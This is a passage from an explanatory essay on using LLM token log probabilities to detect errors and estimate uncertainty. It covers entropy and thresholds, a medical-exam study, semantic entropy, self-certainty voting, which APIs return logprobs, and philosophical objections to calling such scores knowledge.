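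Entropy and margin describe the options at a position and do not depend on which token the program picked, as *ARES* (2025) points out for entropy. If "Monday" has a probability of 0.85 and the program draws "Tuesday", the entropy is fairly low even though the reply contains an unlikely answer. *HALT* (2026), which treats logprobs as a time series to detect false statements, therefore also records the chosen token's rank among the alternatives.

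Several tokens can also split the probability because each starts a correct answer. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) traces this to training. If the correct text continues with "Barack" in one example and "George" in another, each example raises the probability of its name and lowers that of the other, so both names can end up with low probabilities even though both are right.

Many programs combine the scores instead of choosing one. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) studies systems in which a cheap model answers first and a program decides whether to pass the question to a more expensive one. One of its decision rules is a statistical model trained on five token-based scores and on whether past answers were correct. The reader's choice of formula can matter a great deal. Sneiderman tried five ways of combining token probabilities, and the calibration error of a given model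 varied by 0.15 to 0.29 depending on which one he used. (This comes from a personal blog post; a paper was still in preparation.)

### Reading one label and setting a threshold

Classification is the simplest case because the answer can be a single token. The sequence probability, the geometric mean and the lowest token probability are then equal, and length has no effect.

*Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026) used this format with DeepSeek-v3.2, a model with about 685 billion parameters, on exam questions with ten options labelled A to J. Sun's program took the probabilities of the ten letters from the top-20 list and rescaled them to add up to 1. It then recorded the highest probability and the entropy, which would be 2.30 nats if all ten letters were equally likely. It counted an answer as uncertain if the entropy was above 0.8 or the highest probability was below 0.6.

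Such a reading can be wrong for two reasons. The same label may appear more than once, as "Technology" does in OpenAI's headline example, probably because one version of the token starts with a space. The reader should add the probabilities of these versions together. The order of the output also matters. In the pineapple example, the model writes its verdict before its reason. If the reason came first, a sentence like "This pizza has pineapple on it" would make "true" almost certain to follow, and the uncertainty would appear earlier, in the tokens of the reason.

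The pineapple tutorial recommends trusting an answer above 90%, warning the user between 50% and 90%, and asking for clarification below 50%. These limits are round numbers that nobody has checked against real errors. The lowest band would also rarely apply to a true-or-false question if the program always takes the more likely label, because that label has at least half of the two labels' combined probability.

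A better way is to label some examples as right or wrong, use part of them to choose the threshold, and test it on the rest. CVS Health's *White-Box Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to the UQLM package, does this with 100 school mathematics problems, of which GPT-4o got 53 right. It uses the first 50 to choose the thresholds that best balance accepting only right answers with accepting as many right answers as possible, then tests those thresholds on the other 50.

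For the geometric mean averaged over several sampled answers, the best threshold was 0.64. In the second half, 88.5% of the accepted answers were right, and the program accepted 88.5% of all right answers. For P(True), the best threshold was 0.02, and only 52.2% of the accepted answers were right. These figures imply that the program accepted 46 of the 50 answers, so the score filtered out very few. Fifty problems are too few for precise estimates, but the two thresholds show that the best cut-off for a score between 0 and 1 need not be 0.5.

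### What a list of twenty leaves out

OpenAI's models have vocabularies of more than 200,000 tokens, so a list of the top 20 covers about 0.01% of the tokens, but it usually covers most of the probability. In HALT's measurements on 12 models, the top 20 held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability.

To see when the missing logprobs matter, Sneiderman ran four models on his own hardware, which gave him up to about 99,000 logprobs per position, and then shortened the lists. On multiple-choice questions, the calibration error was the same with five alternatives as with the full set. In 140 open-ended texts, about one token in five had more than 1% of its probability outside the top 20. Shortening the lists distorts entropy, but it doesn't affect sequence probability, geometric mean or lowest token probability, because these use only the logprobs of the chosen tokens, which come with the reply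 in any case.

Rescaling a short list of token probabilities can make the entropy look much lower than it is. Suppose an API returns only the five most likely tokens, one with a probability of 0.10 and four with 0.02 each, so that 0.82 of the probability is missing. Rescaling the five to add up to 1 gives an entropy of 1.30 nats. But each missing token must have a probability of 0.02 or less, or it would have made the list, so the true entropy is at least 3.75 nats. *Chainpoll* (2023) describes this problem when OpenAI's API returned only five or six probabilities per position, and rescaling them removed all trace of how much probability was missing.

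*Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which looks for errors in text that GPT models transcribe from images, treats the missing share as one extra token. This can never overstate the entropy, but in the example it gives only 0.71, even further from the true value than the rescaled figure. The paper reports that the gap was negligible in practice with five or ten alternatives, which is plausible for transcription, where most tokens have one obvious continuation.

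A reader can also work out the largest possible error. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) does so by assuming that the missing probability *Q* is spread evenly over all *M* tokens that the list leaves out. In nats, the missing entropy is then at most

$$\Delta H_{\max} = Q\,(\ln M - \ln Q)$$

If a top-20 list covers 95% of the probability and the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, the limit is 0.76 nats, slightly more than the 0.69 nats of entropy in an even choice between two tokens. If the program only draws from the 50 most likely tokens, *M* is 30 and the limit falls to 0.32 nats.

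The list has other gaps that no entropy correction can fill. If a label such as "False" is missing, the reader knows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed. Each alternative is also only one token long, so if the list shows "George" alongside "Washington", the reader can't tell whether "George" would have continued with "Washington" or "Bush". The later logprobs don't help, because they were all computed after the token the program picked.

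Sneiderman also warns that some APIs return raw logits labeled as logprobs. The numbers look similar, but every score computed from them is meaningless. A simple check is whether any value is above zero or the probabilities at a position add up to more than 1, since neither can happen with real logprobs.

### Giving the numbers back to the model

A program can use these scores to decide where a model should revise its output, without showing the model the scores. *REWIND* (2026) finds the token with the highest entropy in a piece of reasoning, then goes back a short way to where the entropy rose most sharply. It has the model rewrite everything from about that point, and a formula based on token probabilities helps determine whether to keep the new version.

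Correa and de Matos instead put the token probabilities into a second prompt. Their program has GPT-4.1-mini write an answer and triggers a revision if the perplexity is above 1.4, if any token has an entropy above 1.5 nats, or if at least three tokens have probabilities below 0.5. For the revision, the program writes a report that lists the uncertain tokens with their probabilities, their alternatives and a few words of context. The model then receives the question, its first answer and this report, and writes a revised answer. In one example, the question is whether artificial general intelligence is likely by 2030. The model wrote "likely" with a probability of 28%, while "unlikely" had 25%, "possible" 20%, "uncertain" 15% and "improbable" 12%.

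Human raters scored the single-pass answers at 78.3% of the quality of a more expensive reasoning model's answers, and the full method's answers at 94.7%. When the report left out the alternatives, the figure was 89.8%, which suggests that the model made some use of them. Correa and de Matos, who work at a company called Monostate, chose the small set of test questions themselves. They did not test a second pass without a report, so part of the improvement may come from having another try. Some revisions made answers worse by changing parts that were correct.

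Sun's results make the "another try" explanation more likely. When his program counted an answer as uncertain, it showed the model that answer with a fixed notice that the entropy had been high, and told it to work the problem out again. This gave 61% of the questions a second attempt and raised accuracy from 60.72% to 84.03%. Giving every question a second attempt raised it to 84.35%. Sun's description suggests that this version used the same notice. If so, the notice was wrong for the 39% of questions that the program had counted as confident, yet accuracy was no lower. Measuring entropy saved computation by selecting which questions to retry, but the truth of the notice seems to have mattered little. Accuracy with the same prompt but no earlier attempt was below the original 60.72%, so the prompt's wording alone does not explain the gain. Sun did not test a second attempt without any mention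 of uncertainty.

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) tested whether confidence figures help when a different copy of the model reads the answer. Three copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, debated each question over three rounds. A program calculated each copy's confidence from its average token entropy, converted it to a scale from 1 to 10, and put it next to that copy's answer in the other copies' prompts. Average accuracy across five tests was 0.54, compared with 0.53 without confidence figures.

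Poor scores only partly explain this small effect. Yoffe and colleagues also tried artificial perfect scores, giving 10 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one. Accuracy reached only 0.57 when the models read these scores as text, but 0.67 when the program used them to change how strongly the network drew on each answer while generating text. A debater that adopted the answer marked 10 would have been right whenever any copy was right, so Mistral-7B made poor use of the scores it read.

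Once the token probabilities are in the prompt, they are ordinary text, and the model that produced them should have no advantage in reading them. A direct test would give the same report to the original model and a different one, with false probabilities in some trials. If both models revised equally well and both followed the false figures, the original model would be acting as an outside reader. No published study appears to have done this with token probabilities.

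The closest evidence comes from Kirchhof and colleagues, who found that models had trouble describing their own answer distribution, but could summarise it faithfully once a program had sampled their answers and shown them the results. To test their scoring method, the researchers also had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash summarise 50 answers per question from a Qwen model. The method scored these summaries above versions with altered facts in 99.8% of cases, and results were similar for summaries written by people. Outsiders could therefore describe Qwen's answer distribution from the same kind of sample, although the study did not compare the outsiders' summaries with Qwen's own.

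## How well token probabilities detect errors, and which services return them

An outside reader can use token probabilities to assess answers only if right answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. The probabilities should also separate right answers from wrong ones better than a confidence figure the model writes down. Multiple-choice exams are a convenient test because the answer is a single letter, so the reader doesn't have to choose a formula for combining the probabilities of several tokens.

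### A test on medical questions

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested three OpenAI models and six open models from Meta, Microsoft and Google on 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. The prompt asked for the letter of the correct answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, in a fixed sentence with no other comment. The temperature was 0. This gave two scores for each answer, the number the model wrote and the probability of the letter token.

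The table shows how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones. The last two columns divide the answers at the token probability that best separated right from wrong, and give the share of right answers on each side.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right above the threshold | Right below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
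| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-8b | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 84% | 48% |
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.60 | 0.74 | 78% | 43% |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |

Token probability did better for every model. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different ranges: 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability.)

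Stated confidence detected errors poorly, largely because it hardly varied. The models nearly always wrote a multiple of five above 80, and GPT-3.5 typically wrote 100. A model that writes 100 after every answer has an AUROC of 0.5, however accurate it is. Token probabilities also clustered near 1, but when the chosen letter was wrong, the model had often given the other letters some probability.

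The best thresholds ranged from 91% to 100%, and for four of the models they rounded to 100%. GPT-4's answers below such a threshold were right only 57% of the time, so a doctor who checked only answers with a token probability of 80% or lower could miss many errors. The paper doesn't describe testing the thresholds on a separate set of questions, and they may work less well on new ones.

Token probability was clearly better than stated confidence for ranking answers, but its advantage in calibration was smaller. GPT-4o's Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.09 with token probability and 0.10 with stated confidence. By another measure of calibration, stated confidence was sometimes better for the larger models. Neither score could be read directly as the probability that an answer was correct.

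Results were similar on exams from India, France, Taiwan and mainland China, with some exceptions. On the mainland Chinese exam, the AUROC of token probability was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b. Entropy over the possible answer tokens worked about as well as the probability of the chosen letter. Perplexity over the whole reply did worse (for Llama 3.1-70b, 0.77 against 0.84), presumably because it also counts the tokens in the fixed sentence and the confidence figure.

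### Why other studies rank the two scores differently

Earlier studies do not all favour token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their answer probabilities, which the researchers estimated by sampling. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models overstated their confidence and that agreement among sampled answers was a better guide. In their tests, methods that used token probabilities did only slightly better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522.

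These studies use different models, questions and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* removes much of this variation. The researchers had five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from four test sets, which gave 20 combinations. Each model wrote a short guess and the probability that it was correct. The researchers then measured the guess's token probability with different text before it, while keeping the guess, its stated probability and whether it was marked correct the same.

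Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.757 when measured under the original prompt, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. Its average fell to 0.568 when the same guess was placed after the bare question. The choice of prompt therefore changed which method scored better on average, although the answers and stated confidence figures were the same. The method with the better AUROC changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the difference was statistically clear in both comparisons. The method with the better calibration error also clearly changed in 8.

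Most of the change came from the instruction. In one test, the researchers told the model to give only a short guess and did not mention confidence. That instruction alone moved the AUROC gap from 0.153 in favour of stated confidence to 0.019 in favour of token probability. This is probably because chat models often answer a bare question with a full sentence, so "Paris" has a low probability as the first word of a reply even if the model would go on to name Paris. Token probability then partly measures whether the model would reply briefly.

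The medical study avoids this problem because Bentegeac and colleagues used the probabilities returned with the reply and asked questions with lettered options. For such questions, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* found that the context changed the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average and never changed which score ranked answers better.

Most developers who request logprobs with a reply measure them under the prompt that produced it. Token probabilities are more likely to mislead developers who score an answer from another source or reuse a threshold after changing the prompt. For the same guesses, the average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 under the original prompt. A threshold of 0.5 would reject most of the guesses after the bare question but accept most of them under the original prompt.

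### What training does to the probabilities

Pretraining favours calibrated token probabilities because of how it penalises errors. At each position, the penalty, or loss, is the negative logprob of the token that really came next. Suppose that in some kind of context the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If a model gives "yes" a probability *p* and "no" the rest, its average loss is

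$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when *p* = 0.7. It rises to 0.76 at *p* = 0.9 and to 1.39 at *p* = 0.99, so training pushes an overconfident model back towards 0.7. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) similarly argue, more generally, that if a model's probabilities were consistently too high or too low, a simple rescaling would reduce its loss, so a well-trained model should have little of that error left.

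Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has a different optimum. If "yes" is right 70% of the time, a model that answers "yes" with probability *p* earns on average

$$R(p) = 0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

This is highest at *p* = 1, so training rewards the model for becoming certain of "yes", even though "yes" is wrong 30% of the time. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which limits the effect.

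OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, using the probabilities of the answer letters. The calibration error rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training. This result covers only one older model and one type of question, but Kadavath and colleagues had also found worse calibration a year earlier in models trained on human preferences.

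Less well-calibrated probabilities can still help detect errors. The GPT-4 that Bentegeac and colleagues tested had been through post-training and still had an AUROC of 0.82. Post-training may also make the scores depend more on the prompt. When *Same Answer, Different Confidence* repeated its main test on the pretrained versions of its five models, the context had a statistically clear effect on the AUROC comparison in 12 of the 20 combinations, compared with 17 for the post-trained versions.

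Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

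$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.6 and the model does better to abstain. Such grading would discourage guessing, but would not by itself restore calibrated token probabilities. A model could learn when to abstain and still give nearly all its probability to one token whenever it answers.

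### Where a high probability misleads

Some wrong answers have very high probabilities. In the medical study, 13% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 37% of GPT-3.5's were above the best threshold, so a reader using that threshold would have accepted them. Changing the scoring formula does not help much if the model has learned a falsehood and every token in the false answer was likely.

Paraphrases cause the opposite error, because several wordings share the probability of one answer.

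Long reasoning creates a further problem, because the final answer depends on the reasoning the model has already written. If *x* is the question, *a* an answer and *r* a possible piece of reasoning, the probability of the answer is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 42 in 60% of its attempts at a problem and to 36 in the other 40%. After it writes "6 times 7 gives the total, so the answer is", the token "42" may have a probability of 0.99. In an attempt where the reasoning leads to 36, the token "36" may also have a probability of 0.99. The final token's probability is close to $P(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given problem $x$ and reasoning $r$. It shows that the answer follows from the reasoning, but not that other attempts would have reasoned differently.

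The AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o may not apply to reasoning models, because the medical study's prompt did not allow for reasoning. Bentegeac and colleagues expect uncertainty to be harder to estimate in reasoning models.

### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Asking the same question several times helps with both paraphrases and reasoning, because the repeated answers show the answer distribution directly. The method in *Semantic Uncertainty* groups sampled answers by meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed this method into a test for errors.

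A program samples about ten answers to a question, and a language model checks which of them entail each other. "1932" and "It opened in 1932" belong together. "In the 1930s" follows from "1932", but "1932" doesn't follow from "in the 1930s", so the vaguer answer gets its own group. The program then calculates the entropy over the groups *c*:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\ln P(c \mid x)$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the combined probability of the answers in a group, rescaled so that the probabilities of all groups add up to 1. If logprobs are not available, the program can use each group's share of the sampled answers instead.

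Suppose someone asks a model ten times when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and six answers give 1932, three give 1930 and one gives 1923, all in different words. Grouping the answers by year gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a semantic entropy of 0.90 nats. Treating every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 2.30 nats. If all ten answers gave 1932 in different words, the semantic entropy would fall to 0, but the entropy over wordings would still be 2.30 nats.

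Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and mathematics problems. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True).

They claim only that the method detects what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change from one random sample to the next. If all ten sampled answers repeat the same misconception, the semantic entropy is 0. Sampling is also not very informative when a question has many correct answers, as Kadavath and colleagues found with programs that differed but all worked.

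The main practical objection is that the method needs many answers and comparisons for each question, which Bentegeac and colleagues say makes it impractical in a clinic. The version that counts answers needs only text, so it can be used with commercial models such as ChatGPT, although Bentegeac and colleagues call the method incompatible with them. Farquhar and colleagues used that version on biographies written by GPT-4, after breaking each biography into separate claims and generating questions to test them.

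In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid repeated sampling by training simple classifiers to predict, from a model's activations on a single answer, whether semantic entropy would be high. On unfamiliar kinds of question, these classifiers detected wrong answers better than ones trained directly to predict whether an answer was right. The activations from a single answer thus contain some information about how much the model's answers would vary, but commercial services generally don't provide access to them.

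### Choosing among reasoning paths

If a program has already sampled several solutions to a problem, it can also use token probabilities to choose one. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, score each solution by how far the model's distributions were from an even spread over the vocabulary:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\bigl(V\,p_{i,j}\bigr)$$

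Here *n* is the number of tokens in the solution, *V* is the vocabulary size, and $p_{i,j}$ is the probability of vocabulary token *j* at position *i*. With the four-word vocabulary used earlier, equal probabilities give 0. The probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 give about 0.20, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 2.08.

This formula weights every vocabulary token equally, so in a real model the score depends mostly on how close to zero the probabilities of the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens are. A top-20 list omits nearly all of them, so someone with only an ordinary API can't calculate self-certainty.

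Kang and colleagues designed self-certainty because perplexity tended to favour responses that never reached an answer. They found this when they sampled 64 solutions per problem from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of these responses had stopped early or fallen into repetition, and repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty gave such responses low scores. It also had little relation to the length of a solution, whereas the other measures they tested favoured longer ones.

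The obvious alternative is to take the most common final answer among the samples. The researchers combined the two by ranking *N* solutions by self-certainty and giving the solution at rank *r* a vote of

$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

If *p* is 0, this is an ordinary majority vote. With eight solutions and *p* = 1.2, the top solution gets about 12 votes and the bottom one gets 1. The table shows the percentage of problems the Llama model got right with each method. Each method used 32 samples per problem for LiveBench-Math and 64 for the other sets. In CRUXEval, the task is to predict the output of a short program, and the other three sets contain mathematics problems.

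| Test | First usable answer | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Weighted vote, *p* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 17.66 | 22.01 | 26.25 | 26.69 |
| GSM8K | 82.08 | 88.90 | 90.99 | 90.95 |
| MATH | 49.09 | 56.70 | 63.40 | 64.10 |
| CRUXEval | 42.93 | 45.83 | 50.42 | 50.85 |

Selecting answers by self-certainty was more accurate than taking the first usable answer but clearly less accurate than a majority vote. Weighting the vote by self-certainty changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on every test, and the researchers found the best values of *p* by trying several. In a single trial on medium-difficulty MATH problems, a reasoning model showed a similar pattern, scoring 84.1% with self-certainty, 87.6% with the majority vote and 88.1% with the weighted vote.

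Self-certainty is more useful when a majority vote can't choose between samples. In a test of writing programs, nearly every sample was different. Picking the program with the highest self-certainty beat generating one program by always taking the most probable token, for both the Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also beat asking the model to pick the most consistent of its own programs.

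### Which services return log probabilities

The companies that sell access to the strongest models have made logprobs harder to obtain. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, still listed a setting for them in late 2026, but warned that support varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models. In August 2025, Microsoft listed logprobs as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models on its cloud service.

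OpenAI relaxed the rule when it added a setting that turns reasoning off. Developers report that models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 return logprobs only with a reasoning effort of "none". In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, users got the logprob of each chosen token in this mode, but requests for two or more alternatives often caused a server error. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another forum thread, got an empty list when the reply had to follow a fixed data format. Such failures could leave a reader with the probability of the chosen label but no margin or entropy.

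Among the newest models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, at an effort of "none", but GPT-6.1 Sol and OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, cannot, according to OpenAI's *model guidance*. OpenAI's *gpt 5.6* guide also lists "none" for GPT-5.6. If the earlier rule still applies, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't return logprobs at all.

Google began returning token log probabilities (logprobs) for Gemini models, then stopped for newer models within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, in July 2025. Later, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's forum why newer models returned none. Someone replied that this was intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". Users in *Were Logprobs disabled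 for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* report that Google's service began rejecting requests it had previously accepted.

Anthropic does not appear to offer logprobs for Claude. Bentegeac and colleagues left Claude out of their study in 2024 because logprobs were unavailable, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* from late July to early September 2026 do not mention them. According to the notes, a new version of Anthropic's Python software removed the temperature setting, which gives developers less control over sampling.

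Companies seldom explain such decisions, but token probabilities can help competitors copy a model or work out details of its design.

| Model | Logprobs in late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes; OpenAI plans to shut both down on 14 January 2027 | Use in published studies and by developers; OpenAI for the date |
| o-series, GPT-5 | No | Microsoft and users' error messages |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes, with reasoning off | Users' tests |
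| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Yes, with reasoning off; alternatives unreliable | Users' tests |
| GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Possibly, with reasoning off | Inference from the supported settings |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Probably not | Inference from the supported settings |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Unclear | One user reports that it works; another says Gemini 2.5 stopped |
| Gemini 3 and later 3.x models | No | Reply on Google's forum |
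| Claude | Apparently not | Exclusion from the 2024 study; no mention in recent release notes |
| Open models such as Llama and Qwen | Yes, for anyone who runs the model | Direct access to the network's output |

The entries based on forum posts could become outdated without notice, but a developer can check any of them with one request. If a model returns no logprobs, a developer can still sample several answers, group them by meaning and count each group, though generating the extra answers takes more computation.

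The medical study will be impossible to repeat in full after 23 October 2026, the date OpenAI has set for shutting down GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. That was the only version of GPT-4o available when Bentegeac and colleagues ran their main tests.

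## The view that text prediction is neither analysis nor knowledge

A sceptic could accept every score in the studies above and still object to the word "judge". On the third view, a model asked how sure it is writes text that is likely to come next, as it does for any other prompt. The number may be useful, but the model does not get it by examining its answer.

### Form without meaning

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known version of this objection. It treats a language as a system of signs, each of which pairs a form with a meaning. In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) defines form as the marks, sounds or bytes themselves, and meaning as their relationship to something outside language. Understanding an expression means working out what someone intended to communicate by it, but a language model's training text supplies only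 the forms.

People still find the output coherent. Bender and colleagues attribute this to readers, who interpret any text in their own language by imagining the writer's beliefs and intentions, even if there are none. They argue that a model stitches together linguistic forms according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning", and they call such a system a stochastic parrot.

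People who wrote "I'm 90% sure" in the training text may have been remembering, calculating or bluffing. The model is trained on their words but has no access to how sure they were.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that models can't plausibly have. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs. If they are right, a written "90%" could still inform someone as a gauge reading does, which fits the view that an outside reader does the assessing.

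### What a prompt asks

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) objects to saying that a language model "knows" things. When someone gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues with "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan argues that the person is really asking which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given the statistics of human text, rather than asking about the Moon landing. The model continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" in the same way, although no fact about the world makes that continuation true.

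Perhaps a model knows which words are likely to follow others, but Shanahan calls it a profound category mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. By the same reasoning, a model could know that "90%" often follows "How sure are you?" without knowing anything about its answer's chance of being right. Shanahan accepts that a model contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

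Shanahan's claim covers only the bare model, which turns text into next-token probabilities, and simple chatbots built around one. He holds that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them on evidence from that world. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can look inside and report back, but a text-only chatbot can't. He argues that the word "belief" fits better as developers add images, web access, the ability to run code, and eventually a body. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejected some readers' interpretation that models can't have beliefs because they are just predictors.

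This objection has less force against some reports of confidence than others. To say how likely it is that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, a model needs some connection to the facts. To say how often it would answer "Burundi", it needs only a connection to itself, so its isolation from the world is no obstacle. (Shanahan makes a similar concession about logic. The validity of an inference doesn't depend on its subject, so he doesn't criticise models' reasoning on the ground that they lack access to the world.)

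### The argument in steps

Applied to a question about confidence, the reasoning of these papers comes to this:

1. "How sure are you?" is one more prompt.
2. The reply is a likely continuation of that prompt.
3. A system can produce a likely continuation without examining its earlier answer.
4. So a reply such as "90%" involves no analysis of the answer, and the model doesn't know how likely the answer is to be right.

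The fact that a system can write a plausible figure without examining its answer doesn't show that a given model did so. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a critic might complete an argument of this kind. The critic can argue that prediction already explains the reply, which makes any talk of analysis superfluous, or that prediction rules analysis out.

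Nobody needs to dispute that the question is a prompt. People also receive a question as input, and what matters is what happens next.

The claim about likely continuations is ambiguous. If "likely" means likely according to the model, the claim is true of almost anything the model writes, including the result of a careful check. If it means likely in human writing, the claim could be false, and post-training makes it less plausible. Shanahan gives the example of an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom some people revere and others revile. A pretrained model might continue "Boris Frump is a" with praise or an insult, while a model trained on human preferences might continue it with "well-known politician". Shanahan thinks the second model still answers a question about likely words, but only among words that users and raters would approve of. However, Damani and colleagues rewarded a model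 for stating confidence that matched its accuracy, which favours the most accurate figure over the one people usually write.

A training objective determines which outputs training rewards, but not how the network produces them. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, as Grzankowski and colleagues point out, and finishing a syllogism about Socrates is a logic task. A network could lower its loss on sums either by memorising the ones it has seen or by learning a procedure for addition. It is also hard to tell in advance what a network will learn. Shanahan writes in *Large Language Models*, a page on his university's website, that he would not have expected next-word training to produce a model that can continue a new pattern from a few examples.

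Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, add that a critic could even call the model a mere number cruncher, since each of its steps is arithmetic. Most critics prefer "next-token predictor" because it describes what the arithmetic achieves. If that is a good reason to use a higher-level description, it may also justify one that is higher still.

Similarly, brain activity and a person's beliefs can both explain the same action, and few people think the first explanation makes the second false. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that some explanations compete. For example, a model trained on people's accounts of their experiences would write similar accounts whether or not it had experiences, so its accounts are poor evidence that it has them.

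Stated confidence is an intermediate case. The high, round figures in the medical study are what one would expect if models merely copied a human habit, but copying alone doesn't explain why GPT-4o's figures had an AUROC of 0.70. The model might also have learned which topics people find difficult, which could explain the result but would involve more than copying.

### What would count as analysis

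Models do sometimes give an answer without checking it against the question. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his son says, "That boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother died instead of the father.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a well-known human mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. The same people can check a claim when they take care, so such failures don't show that a model never checks anything, only that a fluent verdict is weak evidence that it checked.

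A system analyses an answer, in a weak sense, if its verdict depends on features relevant to whether the answer is right. P(True) meets this standard on some tasks. It could not have ranked Qwen-7B's science answers so well if the model had given every answer the same verdict.

Shanahan's discussion of reasoning suggests a stricter sense. He writes that a theorem prover is trustworthy because its computation mirrors the logical steps of the proof. He would fully trust an argument that a model produced by itself only after someone had reverse-engineered the model and found such a mechanism. A high AUROC can't establish that the mechanism exists, because it measures only the model's verdicts, not the steps that led to them.

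### A calibrated weather table

Calibration is also not enough for knowledge. In a hypothetical town, it rains on 80 of the 100 days of the wet season and on 2 of the 100 days of the dry season. A printed table that gives an 80% chance of rain for every wet-season day and 2% for every dry-season day is perfectly calibrated as long as the climate stays the same.

The table also ranks days well. Pairing each of the 82 rainy days with each of the 118 dry ones gives 9,676 pairs. The rainy day has the higher figure in 7,840 of them, and 1,796 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.90, higher than any model's token probabilities achieved in the medical study. But the table has no information about today's sky, and nobody would say it knows whether it will rain.

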